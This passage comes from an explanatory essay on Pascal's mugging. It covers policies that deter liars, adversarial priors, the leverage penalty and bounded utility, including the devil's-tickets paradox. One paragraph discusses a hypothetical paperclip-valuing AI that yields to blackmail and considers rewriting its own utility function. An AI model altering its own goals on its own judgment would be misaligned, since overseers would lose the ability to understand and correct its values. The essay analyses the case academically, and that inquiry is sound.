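Even without such evidence, finite rewards cancel only if the two sides balance almost perfectly. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. But having no reason to favour either side is different from knowing that they are equal. If the chance of the reward is about 10^−16 and the prize is 10^24 happy days, Pascal should pay if doing so improves that chance by more than one part in 100 million. If refusing has the tiny advantage instead, he keeps his wallet, but his decision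 still depends on a difference he could never measure.

This problem can arise without a mugger. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* wrote that the next rock you see might be an all-powerful alien with demands of its own. The commenter concluded that if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory".

### Naming the prize last

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so nobody would want to go first. The game is the same if the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins when m × 1/n is greater than 1. The mugger plays this version with Pascal, who has to state a probability of 1/n before he hears the prize. *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* puts the complaint in logical terms. Its mugger threatens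 Pascal and claims that for every probability P there is a loss X large enough to make paying worthwhile. The paper objects that P should depend on X.

Waiting to hear the prize before setting his credence doesn't by itself protect Pascal. If his credence in a promise of N days is 10^−6/√N, it falls as N grows, but his expected return, 10^−6 × √N, still rises and exceeds one unit once N is above 10^12.

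*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects Baumann's solution for a related reason. The mugger would use the same magic to produce any reward, so what matters is whether the magic exists. A commenter objected that the content of a promise matters too, because even if Pascal gives a probability of 10^−30 to the mugger keeping any promise, he should expect the mugger to succeed after hearing him promise an easy card trick. The author answered that a card trick done by real magic is still just as improbable. This seems right. As the promises grow, Pascal can rule out card tricks and ordinary wealth as ways the mugger could keep them, but a small credence in unlimited magic would remain. That credence leaves him exposed unless he has a reason to doubt that magic which can produce 10^16 happy days can also produce 10^30.

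*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* criticizes Baumann for doing little more than calling a fixed probability implausible, and looks for a stronger argument. If the mugger could be any possible computer program, no computer can work out what fraction of such muggers keep their promises. But a shopkeeper could also be any possible program, and people still reasonably estimate how likely shopkeepers are to give them their change.

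Hiller and Hasan's Pascal at first refuses to name exact odds for a reward he hasn't heard. He gives only a range for the probability, from "infinitesimally above zero" to one in 10 quadrillion, because the mugger might promise a round square cake or a reward so extravagant that Pascal would want to lower any figure he had already given.

The effect of this depends on how he chooses when his credence is a range. For a promise of 10^18 happy days, his expected gain lies between a loss of about one unit and a profit of 99. If he judges each act by the worst figure in its range, as infra-Bayesian agents do, he keeps his wallet. But the mugger can instead threaten to take that many happy days away. Refusing then has an expected loss of between almost nothing and 100 units, while paying loses him one, so by the same rule he pays. He could resist both versions by changing his plans only when every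 credence in the range favours it, but he would then also ignore a true warning whenever the lower end of his range was close enough to zero.

### Policies that attract or deter muggers

So far, Pascal has taken the mugger's arrival as given. But people are more likely to try a trick on someone who falls for it.

Suppose 100 liars are willing to try the story on Pascal, and an attempt costs each of them a fifth of a wallet in time and effort. Pascal replaces his wallet after every loss, and everybody knows his policy. There is also a 10^−16 chance that a real Operator will come, whatever his policy is, and offer 10^18 happy days. In units of one wallet, the results are:

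| Pascal's policy | Average profit for a liar | Liars who try | Expected gain from the Operator | Pascal's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pay one time in ten | −0.1 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Never pay | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Pascal always pays, he attracts so many liars that they take everything he expects to gain. He can keep them away by refusing, or by paying at random one time in ten, which is too rarely to cover a liar's costs.

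A deterrent policy is hard to stick to. If no liar has a reason to approach, anyone who approaches is either an Operator or a liar who has misjudged Pascal, so Pascal may be tempted to make an exception. Once liars learn that he makes exceptions, they will come back. To stick to the policy, he has to either bind himself to it or care enough about his reputation.

Now suppose the Operator would offer 10^21 days instead of 10^18. The expected gain from always paying rises to 100,000 units. The same 100 liars turn up and take their 100 wallets, which leaves a net result of 99,900. Paying one time in ten yields 10,000, and never paying yields nothing. Pascal can't limit his losses by paying only for very large promises, because the liars will simply make very large promises. Always paying beats always refusing whenever

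credence in the Operator × size of the prize > wallets lost to liars

The right-hand side is limited because Pascal can't lose more than he owns, but the left-hand side can grow without limit unless his credence falls as the prize grows. An agent that chooses its policy by expected utility is therefore open to the same attack as one that chooses each act that way, though the attacker has to promise it a larger prize.

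Paying 100 times also may not give Pascal 100 separate chances of a reward. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* compared the offer to a game that may be impossible to win. If Pascal mostly doubts that Operators exist, he could keep paying forever without improving his chances much.

Refusal works better against threats, at least when the person making them wants only the money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that an agent can commit itself to ignoring blackmail while still accepting trades that benefit both sides. If everyone knows that threats never work on Pascal, a blackmailer has no reason to make one. But someone might carry out the threat anyway, out of malice or stubbornness. If Pascal's credence that he faces such a person is 10^−30, and 10^40 lives are at stake, refusing loses 10^10 lives in expectation.

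*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a more drastic commitment. A blackmailer threatens an AI that wants only paperclips, saying he will wipe out paperclips across an infinite universe. The AI gives in even if its credence in the threat is as low as 10^−12. To protect itself, it might rewrite its utility function so that giving in is no longer the best choice. But it must judge this change by its current utility function. Any chance that the blackmailer will carry out the threat anyway counts against the change, weighted by the same enormous stakes.

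### Planning for mistaken estimates

Pascal can also plan for his own mistakes, as Arnauld advises in Russell's dialogue. Russell argues that what an agent should do given the strength of its evidence can differ from what it should plan to do when it estimates that strength. In the simple case of two kinds of mugger, planning protected Pascal from an offer that looked 50% profitable but not from one that looked worth a hundred times its price.

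Russell then uses a more complex model, in which Pascal is about 95% confident that the true probability that a mugger is honest, given the mugger's appearance, lies between 10^−20 and 10^−12. Pascal's estimates typically miss the true probability by up to a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Arnauld calculates that if Pascal's estimate is 10^−12, he should divide it by 225, which would make him refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return but accept one who offers a thousandfold return. If his estimate is 10^−20, he should multiply it by about 1,500.

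The protection may be weaker than Arnauld thinks. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale with standard deviations of two and three orders of magnitude, as Russell specifies, an estimate of 10^−12 implies a typical true probability of about 10^−14.8. But expected utility depends on the average probability, which the few muggers with much better odds raise to about 10^−11.6. This is higher than the original estimate, so Pascal should be slightly more willing to pay. A model with fewer such muggers would give a real discount, but the discount would be finite, so a large enough offer would still outweigh it.

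### Priors that look for adversaries

*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* suggests building suspicion into the agent's starting credences. The agent would use the universal prior in ordinary situations but heavily penalise claims from a less intelligent adversary, with a larger penalty for a wider gap in intelligence. The paper concedes that an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary would not look like an attack, so the penalty would protect Pascal from a stupid mugger but not from a brilliant one, who would take his money without his noticing.

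The post lists what such a prior should do but doesn't construct one, and it gives no measure of intelligence or method for recognising an adversary. A commenter objected that the universal prior already covers worlds full of adversaries, so a reasoner who could compute it would need no separate detector. People can't compute it, so they rely on rough rules and social institutions. For example, society punishes anyone who demands money under threat of mass murder, even when the threat isn't credible. A detector would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, because if it missed one liar in 10^20, a promise of 10^40 happy days could still sway the agent.

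*Adversarial Priors*, a reply to that post, considers the principle that an ideal agent never rewards people for lying to it, and concludes that an agent following it strictly would reject too many true statements just because a liar could profit from making them. The author compares this to executing everyone so that a murderer can't benefit from refusing to confess. The agent does better to accept some exploitation and set its level of trust where the combined loss from believing lies and rejecting truths is lowest. Other people gain if that level is too high, so they can be of little help in choosing it unless they give arguments the agent can check.

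This works well for used cars and business deals, where both kinds of loss are limited. In Pascal's mugging, the loss from rejecting a true promise has no limit, so the same calculation can lead the agent to trust everyone.

Checking is less reliable when the adversary expects it. *Paranoia* describes a buyer who wants a used car inspected, but the dishonest seller also owns the inspection company and the agency that certifies inspectors. According to the essay, there is no clear solution against opponents who predict how you will judge evidence and choose what to show you accordingly. People often respond by refusing information. A general who suspects that the enemy controls his spies may ignore their reports, and American courts keep much of the evidence from juries. Pascal could likewise walk away before the mugger speaks, but he already has some credence in magical benefactors, so ignoring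 this mugger does not solve the underlying problem if he calculates expected utilities in full.

Another comment on *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* proposes a much simpler solution, a prior for bets worth X that shrinks at least as fast as 1/X. This needs no detector and works equally well against stupid and brilliant muggers. But the proposal assumes this rate of decline, and Pascal needed a reason to believe in it.

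## The leverage penalty: lower priors for claims of great influence

Pascal could resist any mugger if his credence fell as fast as the promised prize grew, but he needs a reason for it to fall that fast. The economist Robin Hanson offered one in 2007, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. If the fate of a great many people depends on one person's choice, very few people can be in that position, so each of us should start out thinking it unlikely that we are. Hanson was writing about threats rather than prizes, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes his suggestion that large numbers of victims should have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) develops the idea and calls it a leverage penalty.

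### Why the number drops out

The rationale is a counting argument. Suppose that at most 10 decisions settle any one person's fate, and that at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision. A population of M people then contains at most 100 × M links between someone who decides and someone affected. Anyone who holds the fate of N people accounts for N of those links, so at most 100 × M/N people can be in that position. That is at most 100/N of the population, whatever its size. The factor of 100 matters little, so we can take the prior probability of being in that position to be 1/N.

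Now suppose the agent receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of R. As long as the credence stays small, it rises from 1/N to about R/N, and the expected number of lives at stake is

R/N × N = R

Because N cancels out, an agent with million-to-one evidence acts as if a million lives depended on the choice, whether the mugger claims 3↑↑↑3 lives or far more. The mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number and has to produce better evidence.

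We can apply the leverage penalty to Bostrom's dialogue if we change the dialogue so that the happy days go to N different strangers, whose days Pascal values as much as his own. The wallet is still worth one unit, and his credence that the mugger will keep his promise is still 10^−16.

| Happy days promised | Expected gain at a fixed credence | With the penalty but no doubt about the magic | With both |
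|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 | 1 | 10^−16 |
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 1 | 10^−16 |

The third column shows why the penalty isn't enough by itself. Pascal expects one happy day from any promise, so he'll give up anything worth less than one unit. In *Pascal's Muggle*, someone who gives the mugger's promise a probability of exactly 1/N works out that five dollars will save one life on average. That is worse than some charities, so he offers a penny to save 1/500 as many people. The mugger agrees. The smaller promise is 500 times more probable, so the man pays the penny and still expects to save one life.

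The penalty alone also leaves expected utility undefined. If there is a possible promise for every N, each adds 1/N × N = 1 to the sum, which therefore doesn't converge. So Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the universal prior's penalty for complexity. If the shortest program for a scenario with N people has K(N) bits, its contribution is

2^−K(N) × 1/N × N = 2^−K(N)

In a language where no program is the beginning of another, these terms add up to at most 1.

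The complexity penalty alone can offset modest promises. Yudkowsky says Bostrom's figure of 10^18 days is too small to show the problem, since 60 bits of complexity would offset it and he would readily assign a lower probability than that to a random stranger running the universe. Offsetting a promise of 10^100 lives, a googol, would take 332 bits. But offsetting a googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol, would take about 3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the complexity penalty provides, because the number can be described in a few words.

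Some large population sizes N can have probabilities far above 1/N, even though the probabilities of all possible sizes must add up to 1 and so can't all exceed 1/N. Suppose the population is 10^(10^k) with probability 1/2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and each is far greater than 1/N. A mugger only has to pick numbers like these, which the universal prior favours because they have short descriptions.

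### The man who can't believe the sky

In Yudkowsky's example, a man claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a computer simulation, and offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. You refuse because you think the probability that you could affect so many people is about one in a googolplex.

The man's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in their folds. A gap opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard, and people in the next street scream. You still refuse to pay him. You're prepared to believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but not that he'll save a googolplex of people if you pay. He offers to rearrange the planets, and you tell him that wouldn't convince you either.

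To overcome the prior, you would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex, which no human being can ever get. At a million bits per second, a century of experience comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits. If each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, the ratio for the whole century can't exceed about 10^(4 × 10^16). Yudkowsky allows a far more generous limit of 10^(10^26), but that is still far below a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). The chance of error is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. The chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced the same experience is much greater than one in a googolplex, so in practice your prior might as well be zero.

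A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. You calculate that, if she is right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so her equations imply that people on Earth today can affect a googolplex of lives. You tell her the equations must be wrong. She wonders whether the effects of her actions might cancel out exactly. You answer that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence is probably at least one part in ten trillion, and a googolplex divided by ten trillion is still practically a googolplex.

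Yudkowsky noticed that someone can hold these beliefs and still act sensibly, so this objection to the penalty is less decisive than it looks. In his second version of the scene, the promise is 3↑↑↑3 lives. After the sky opens, the victim still thinks the promise is extremely improbable, but he hands over the five dollars. He would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance to seeing such a thing, so he multiplies his credence in the promise by a billion. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the expected value of paying is then a billion lives.

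Yudkowsky prefers this to stubborn refusal but finds it suspiciously clever, and he is nervous about someone paying while almost certain that it does no good. He says he would instead refuse before the sky opens, then conclude afterwards that he had been wrong to give the story such a tiny prior, and start again. A well-calibrated person shouldn't expect to see ten-billion-to-one evidence for something with a prior of 10^−100 until they are ten billion days old. If they see it sooner, the prior was probably mistaken.

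The mugger can fairly reply that if Yudkowsky would take the offer seriously after seeing the sky open, and that sight favours the mugger's claim by at most 10^(10^26) to one, then his credence now must be at least about one in 10^(10^26). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, that is enough to justify accepting the offer. Yudkowsky admits to being incoherent, but attributes this to having too little time to work out everything his beliefs imply. He argues that seeing real evidence may reveal a mistake that imagining it doesn't, so the mugger has to actually open the sky. Yudkowsky concedes that the rule for when to reconsider a prior is not fully specified. The rule also gives up some of the protection, because a prior that the agent can revise upwards after a convincing enough display is no longer tied to 1/N.

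### How much evidence 10^50 lives would take

The leverage penalty allows an agent to believe in great influence given enough evidence, though it looks like a ban when the numbers are as large as a googolplex. The prior for affecting 10^50 lives is 10^−50, and log₂(10^50) is about 166, so 166 bits of evidence are enough to bring the hypothesis to even odds. If you toss a coin 166 times and write down the results, you will believe in a sequence that had about the same prior probability.

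*Pascal's Muggle* calculates this penalty for humanity's actual position. Suppose the reachable universe could one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and about 10^11 humans have lived on Earth before any of that life exists. If up to ten decisions determine each century's fate, the prior probability of being one of those early humans is around 10^−68, a penalty of 226 bits. Looking around the room provides enough evidence to overcome this, since hardly any of the other 10^80 centuries would contain the same experience. If only 10,000 people ever make a major contribution to preventing human extinction, believing you are one of them requires just 23 or so more bits of evidence.

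The bits have to be independent, though, and it is hard for a new argument to provide 166 independent bits. Even a speech of thousands of letters may add only a few bits if the speaker might be lying. People also hallucinate, and misjudge arguments, far more often than once in 10^50 attempts. But the argument doesn't have to provide most of the evidence, because being on Earth already does. Someone who accepts the 10^−50 at face value, but uses ordinary human error to dismiss all the evidence against it, can never change their mind, and by the same reasoning should doubt that they live on Earth.

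Simulations would reduce the influence but not eliminate it. If the experience of looking around this room occurs 10^20 times in simulations for every time in base reality, the 10^80 centuries shrink to an expected 10^60.

### Where the counting breaks down

A bystander who overhears the mugger has no influence over the N people, so she seems free to believe the claim that Pascal has to reject, although both heard the same words. If she were to pay on his behalf, she would apparently have to stop believing it.

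The reply is that the penalty applies to where someone is as well as to what they control, because hardly any of the N people are standing next to the one who decides their fate. Imagine a planet of 10^50 people, each living alone, that holds a lottery with a single winner. Pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one household in a billion, so there are 10^41 false officials and one real one. A woman who opens her door to an official should put the chance that he is genuine at about one in 10^41, and so should the neighbours watching from across the road. On this understanding, the penalty is the ratio of true claims to false ones in a very large population.

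But the penalty then depends on the population. The mugger could say that the world contains only a few billion people, and that he'll create N more if Pascal pays. If Pascal refuses, the N people among whom his position would be rare never exist. Pascal's credence would therefore have to depend on whether he pays, and the usual formula for expected utility assumes that it doesn't.

The counting argument also fails for infinite populations. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes that everyone in such a population could affect N people. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., the first could decide the fate of the first N, the second the fate of the next N, and so on. Everyone would then decide the fate of N people, and nobody's fate would depend on more than one decision. Yudkowsky suspects that the problem lies with infinity, but cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, so the penalty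 depends on an unsettled question in physics.

The same page applies the penalty to global warming, a more familiar example than dark energy. Any remedy would affect perhaps trillions of future people, so the penalty gives humanity a one-in-trillions prior chance of being able to do anything about it. A century of measurements can overcome that prior, because a trillion is only 40 bits. Belief in the dark energy equations is harder to justify. We could accept them and reject the idea that we are early humans. If a googolplex of people will exist, some of them will have experiences like ours by accident, and perhaps we are among them. But that would undermine the telescope data that supported the equations.

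A penalty based on the number of people affected does nothing when the reward goes to one person. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal says the mugger offered the 1,000 quadrillion happy days to him personally. The penalty could count days instead. If the offer is honest, Pascal will live for more than 10^18 days and spend only one of them in the alley, so a day chosen at random from his life has less than a 10^−18 chance of being that one. But the mugger could instead offer a single day that is 10^18 times as happy, which would add no extra days to count.

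Yudkowsky also states the penalty in terms of the nodes of a causal network, meaning any events that cause other events. The penalty still applies to a mugger who promises more intense happiness, if such happiness requires more events in the brain. Otherwise, the mugger can avoid the penalty.

Counting nodes gives less protection to an AI that values paperclips. A human who hears that N people depend on one choice can ask why they would be the one who chooses rather than one of the N. The AI can't plausibly be one of N paperclips, because it is thinking and paperclips don't think. That evidence cancels the penalty, so the protection is strongest for an agent that cares about beings like itself.

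### Evidence that an adversary can stage

If expected lives depend only on R, an adversary will try to raise R. A victim who thinks he is saving a billion lives would give up much more than five dollars, so the adversary stands to gain a lot from a convincing display.

The chance of fraud limits how strong the evidence for a claim can be, as with Stewart's card scores. If a trickster has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given display, the display can't favor the claim by more than a million to one.

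Genuine powers are also poor evidence for the promise. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 10^−30 to the stranger having unlimited powers, and 10^−30/N to the stranger having them and N lives depending on Pascal's five dollars. A being with these powers could open the sky just as easily if it were lying about the lives. Seeing the sky open may convince Pascal that the powers are real, but the first hypothesis remains N times as probable as the second, so the expected number of lives he would save is still at most about one. The victim in Yudkowsky's second dialogue reaches a billion lives only by treating the sky as evidence for the promise itself.

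Some people would pay the stranger only after the sky opens, without using a leverage penalty. Before the display, a policy of paying attracts liars. Afterwards, paying him encourages nobody else, because he clearly doesn't need the money and a fraud would have spent more than five dollars on the effects. Similarly, robbers carry guns because people hand over money to robbers with guns, and they would use bananas if people paid robbers who pointed those. On this view, the penalty crudely distorts an agent's beliefs to fix a problem in its policy. A better rule would give no credit for a large number that someone has merely asserted, while still having the agent care more about 20,000 birds than 2,000 when it can check the figures.

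This has the same weakness as Pascal's policies for deterring liars, since a large enough promise outweighs anything liars could take from him. Supporters of the policy reply that a huge world would contain many agents who reason alike, perhaps including the people the mugger offers to save and the civilisation that built his computers. If all of them paid anyone who named a big enough number, the losses would be astronomical too. Nobody has shown whether those losses would be larger than the promised gains.

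### Larger and larger populations

The reply about similar agents leads to a deeper problem. Suppose an agent chooses one policy for all its copies and values every life equally, however many there are. Take a world with N copies of the agent and no Matrix Lords, where one copy in 10^10 meets an impostor. If the policy is to pay, the copies lose five dollars N/10^10 times. This world is much more probable than one where a single copy decides the fate of N people, so the agent should refuse to pay, which so far supports the penalty.

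Now consider a world with N^2 copies, of whom N meet a real Matrix Lord. Each of the N decides the fate of N people, and paying saves N^2 lives. This world is less probable than the previous one, but its description is only slightly longer, and the number of lives exceeds the number of wallets by a factor of more than N. The agent should pay. But there might also be N^2 copies and no Matrix Lords, which is more probable and favours refusing. Then there might be N^3 copies, of whom N^2 meet a real one, and so on. The agent's answer depends on where it stops, as with the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

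All of these worlds are consistent with the counting argument. In the world with N^2 copies, N of them each influence N people, which is a share of 1/N, and the share is the same in the world with N^3. The penalty limits the share of people in a world who can have great influence, but it doesn't limit the size of the world, and the total at stake grows with that size.

Defenders of the penalty can reject the way this argument weights large worlds. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it gets to bet on which. Someone who values each person's winnings equally should bet on two people at odds of up to two to one, because that bet pays out twice if it wins. This amounts to weighting each world by its population. If the agent drops that weighting and considers only what share of the people in each world are in its position, it gets roughly 1/N for the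 mugger's claim. But then its beliefs no longer match the policy it would choose for all its copies.

Yudkowsky's combined prior avoids the divergence differently. He imagines that every possible universe exists and has an amount of "reality" that halves with every extra bit in its program. Each universe divides this amount among all its nodes, so a world with N^3 copies has no more reality in total than an equally simple world with one. He calls this "magical reality fluid" to remind himself and others that it isn't an explanation. The sums converge because the total amount of reality is finite. If each node's value is bounded, this also bounds the total value, so the solution relies partly on bounding utility, which the next section discusses.

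### Choosing a prior for its consequences

Many people first object that the penalty reverses the proper order of reasoning. An agent should look at the world, form beliefs and then decide what to do. With the penalty, it changes its beliefs because they lead to an embarrassing decision. Philosophers sometimes criticize such a prior as "dogmatic".

One defence is that all learning from experience depends on a prior that experience can't justify. If a coin lands heads 99 times in a row, most people expect heads again. But someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely should still think the next toss is fifty-fifty. To learn anything, we have to begin by favouring simple patterns, and it would be circular to defend that habit by its past successes. We accept it because we couldn't get by otherwise. If an agent can't make decisions without a prior against vast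 influence, perhaps it should accept that prior for the same reason.

Many other priors would be equally usable. An agent that favoured simple hypotheses, with one arbitrary exception, could still learn nearly everything. Usability alone therefore doesn't explain why credence should fall as 1/N rather than 1/N^2, or why the penalty should apply to lives but not to paperclips. Hanson's counting argument does give a reason for 1/N, at least in finite worlds with beings like us, so there the penalty has more support than the defence of dogmatism alone provides. Some defenders go further and give infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to learn about those outcomes.

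Even a justified prior helps only when the agent is unsure of the odds. If Pascal knew for certain that a machine had a 10^−16 chance of producing 10^30 happy days, no prior would give him a reason to refuse.

Another approach bases the prior on experience. Most things that people do have modest effects, so an agent might start with a bell curve for the value of its actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When someone estimates that an action is worth x, with a typical error of σ, the agent's revised estimate is

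x / (1 + σ^2)

A careful estimate of 10 with an error of 0.5 becomes 8. The error in a wild guess is probably about as large as the guess itself, so σ is close to x. A guess of 10 then becomes about 0.1 and a guess of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so the mugger's promise is worth less the larger it is.

This gives stronger protection than the leverage penalty, but it also makes the agent reject true claims of great value. Under a bell curve, a true value of 1,000 is less probable than an ordinary one by a factor of about e^500,000, or some 720,000 bits. The leverage penalty for the same value is 10 bits. No realistic amount of evidence could convince an agent with this prior that vaccines do as much good as they do. A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve for the order of magnitude, penalizes large values less but also protects less. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain on that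 scale, a claim of 10^18 shrinks to a typical value of 10^9, and a claim of 10^36 shrinks to 10^18. The mugger can again win by promising more. A lifetime of ordinary decisions also seems unlikely to teach anyone much about visitors from other dimensions.

### Splitting one offer into many

If an agent's credence falls faster than the promised prize grows, a mugger can't gain by promising more. But *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger can then break one large offer into a billion small ones, each of which seems believable, and the agent accepts them all. It recommends a credence that falls in exact proportion to the size of the prize, because the agent then gives the same answer to one offer of $20 as to 2,000 offers of a penny.

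This is true only if the credence depends on the prize relative to the price. Suppose Pascal's credence is k × price/prize. Every offer then has an expected return of k times its price, and he refuses them all if k is below 1. Hanson's penalty depends on the number of people affected, not on the price. An agent with a 1/N prior expects one life from a promise of N lives or of N/500, so it may refuse the first at five dollars and accept the second at a penny. It can then accept the second 500 times, paying five dollars in total. Adding a complexity penalty lowers the price at which this happens, but some price is always low enough.

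The leverage penalty therefore doesn't meet the standard of unchanged choice, and it isn't meant to, since good evidence should change the agent's choice. Combined with a complexity penalty, it does give bounded loss per attack if the agent counts value in people and a liar could have produced the same evidence. Pascal then never expects to save more than about one life, or a hundred on the looser count, so a single mugger can't get more from him than he would pay to save that many people for certain.

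Pascal can limit his total losses only if he learns from being cheated. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes that k should shrink each time a mugger fails to deliver. If k starts at 8 and halves with every failure, Pascal pays three times, is indifferent to the fourth offer and refuses the fifth. But the lower k has to carry over to the next mugger. If k returns to 8 for every stranger with a new story, each of them can cheat him three times, and his total losses have no limit.

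## Bounded utility: limiting how much any outcome can matter

The leverage penalty lowers the agent's credence in large prizes, and it works only for some kinds of prize. Bounded utility instead limits the stakes for every kind of prize. An agent with bounded utility assigns every outcome a utility between a floor and a ceiling, so beyond some point, promising a bigger prize hardly makes an offer more attractive.

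### How large a preference an adversary can reverse

Suppose the planted hypotheses together have a credence of e, and under all the other hypotheses act a is better than act b by an average of D. By the condition in the first section, the agent switches to b only if e times the planted stakes is at least (1 − e) × D. The adversary can do no better than make a lead to the worst possible outcome and b to the best, so the stakes can't exceed B, the distance between the agent's highest and lowest utility. The adversary can therefore reverse the agent's preference only if

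D ≤ eB / (1 − e)

Like the earlier condition, this doesn't cover a hypothesis that explains away the agent's evidence, as the friend's cancelled walk did.

An agent that switches to b gives up D, judged by its old credences. It therefore loses at most eB/(1 − e) per attack. This bound requires no assumptions about how liars behave or how many people the world contains.

If e is one in a million, the limit is about a millionth of the range. The walker's utilities run from 0 to 10, so the adversary could reverse an advantage of at most about 0.00001. Taking the umbrella is better by 1, so the adversary could change the walker's mind only if the planted hypothesis had a credence of at least one in eleven.

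Bostrom's Pascal assigns a credence of 10^−16 to the mugger's promise and values his wallet at one happy day. A long life lasts about 30,000 days.

| Adversary's share of credence | Range of utility, in happy days | Largest advantage the adversary can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 30,000 | 0.03 days |
| 10^−6 | 10^10 | 10,000 days |
| 10^−16 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^−12 days |
| 10^−16 | 10^20 | 10,000 days |

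If the whole range of Pascal's utility function is worth one long life, the mugger can get at most about a quarter of a microsecond of happiness from him. Pascal keeps his wallet as long as the range is below 10^16 days of happiness. If the range is 10^20 days, he will give up 27 years of happiness for a promise he is almost certain is false.

A bound therefore guarantees very little unless the range is small compared with 1/e times the ordinary stakes. An agent that cares about the long-term future may want a much wider range. If it values each of the 10^80 centuries of life in Yudkowsky's example equally, an adversary with a credence of 10^−16 can make it lose up to 10^64 of them.

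In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines such an agent, Pascal. Every fifty years, Satan offers him a coin toss on humanity's behalf. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next offer. The chance of getting at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected number of happy planets is a thousand. Kosonen notes that this can happen even if Pascal's utility is bounded, as long as the upper bound is high enough and the lower bound is low enough.

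### Repeated attacks, high credences and threats

An agent with bounded utility still pays the mugger something, because even a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling has some value. Kosonen adds that the agent may lose everything if the mugger keeps coming back with the same offer. When e is one in a million, the agent can lose up to a millionth of its utility range on each visit, so a million visits could take all of it. The total loss can't exceed B, the distance from the ceiling to the floor. That technically meets the standard of bounded total loss, but B is everything the agent has to lose. To do better, the agent has to trust the mugger less after each broken promise.

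The guarantee also disappears when the planted hypothesis is probable. If e is one half, as when the Philosophy Defense Force makes one duplicate of Dr. Evil, the limit is B, so the adversary can reverse any preference. At a credence of 0.999, the limit is 999B.

Bounded utility can even weaken the defence that works against such hypotheses. In the earlier example, stakes of 1,000,000 against 1 gave base reality about a thousand times as much influence as the simulation, despite a credence of only 0.001. Now suppose the agent's utility for x units of value is

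u(x) = x / (x + 100)

which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. The stakes become about 0.0099 in the simulation and 0.9999 in base reality. Their ratio has fallen from a million to about a hundred, so the simulation now has ten times as much influence as base reality. A narrow range protects the agent from muggers by compressing large stakes, but it was the large stakes in base reality that protected it from simulators.

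An agent whose utility is near its upper bound has little to gain and almost the whole range to lose, so a mugger who can't tempt it with rewards will switch to threats. To limit the force of threats, the agent also needs a lower bound, which is harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that each extra year of a bad life is less bad than the one before.

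Kosonen gives an example in which an agent chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads produces a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads produces a far larger number of unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If either number of unhappy lives would already bring utility close to its lower bound, the agent may choose the second gamble for the sake of the extra lollipop.

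### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox explains why people might accept a ceiling despite such results. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

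Every exchange looked like a good one, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- Timidity: in some cases, a tiny reduction in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size.
- Recklessness: for any sure prize and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that this probability of winning it is better than the sure prize.
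- Intransitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If the ranking isn't timid, he can always find a prize large enough to make the next small reduction in probability worthwhile. A finite number of these reductions brings the probability as close to zero as he likes. If the ranking is also transitive, the final ticket is better than the original one. The ranking is then reckless, which is almost the same as being fanatical.

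An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. To beat a sure prize of utility u with a gamble that wins with probability p, the devil must offer a prize with utility above u/p. He can always do this if utility is unlimited, but not if it has an upper limit and p is small enough.

If the agent's utility for x years of life is x/(x + 100), it accepts the first five exchanges and reaches a ticket for 100,000 years with a probability of about 0.995. These years have a utility of 1/1.001. Utility can't exceed 1, so no prize can be more than 1.001 times as good. The next exchange multiplies the probability by 0.999, and 1.001 × 0.999 is 0.999999, which is less than 1. The agent therefore refuses, however many years the exchange offers.

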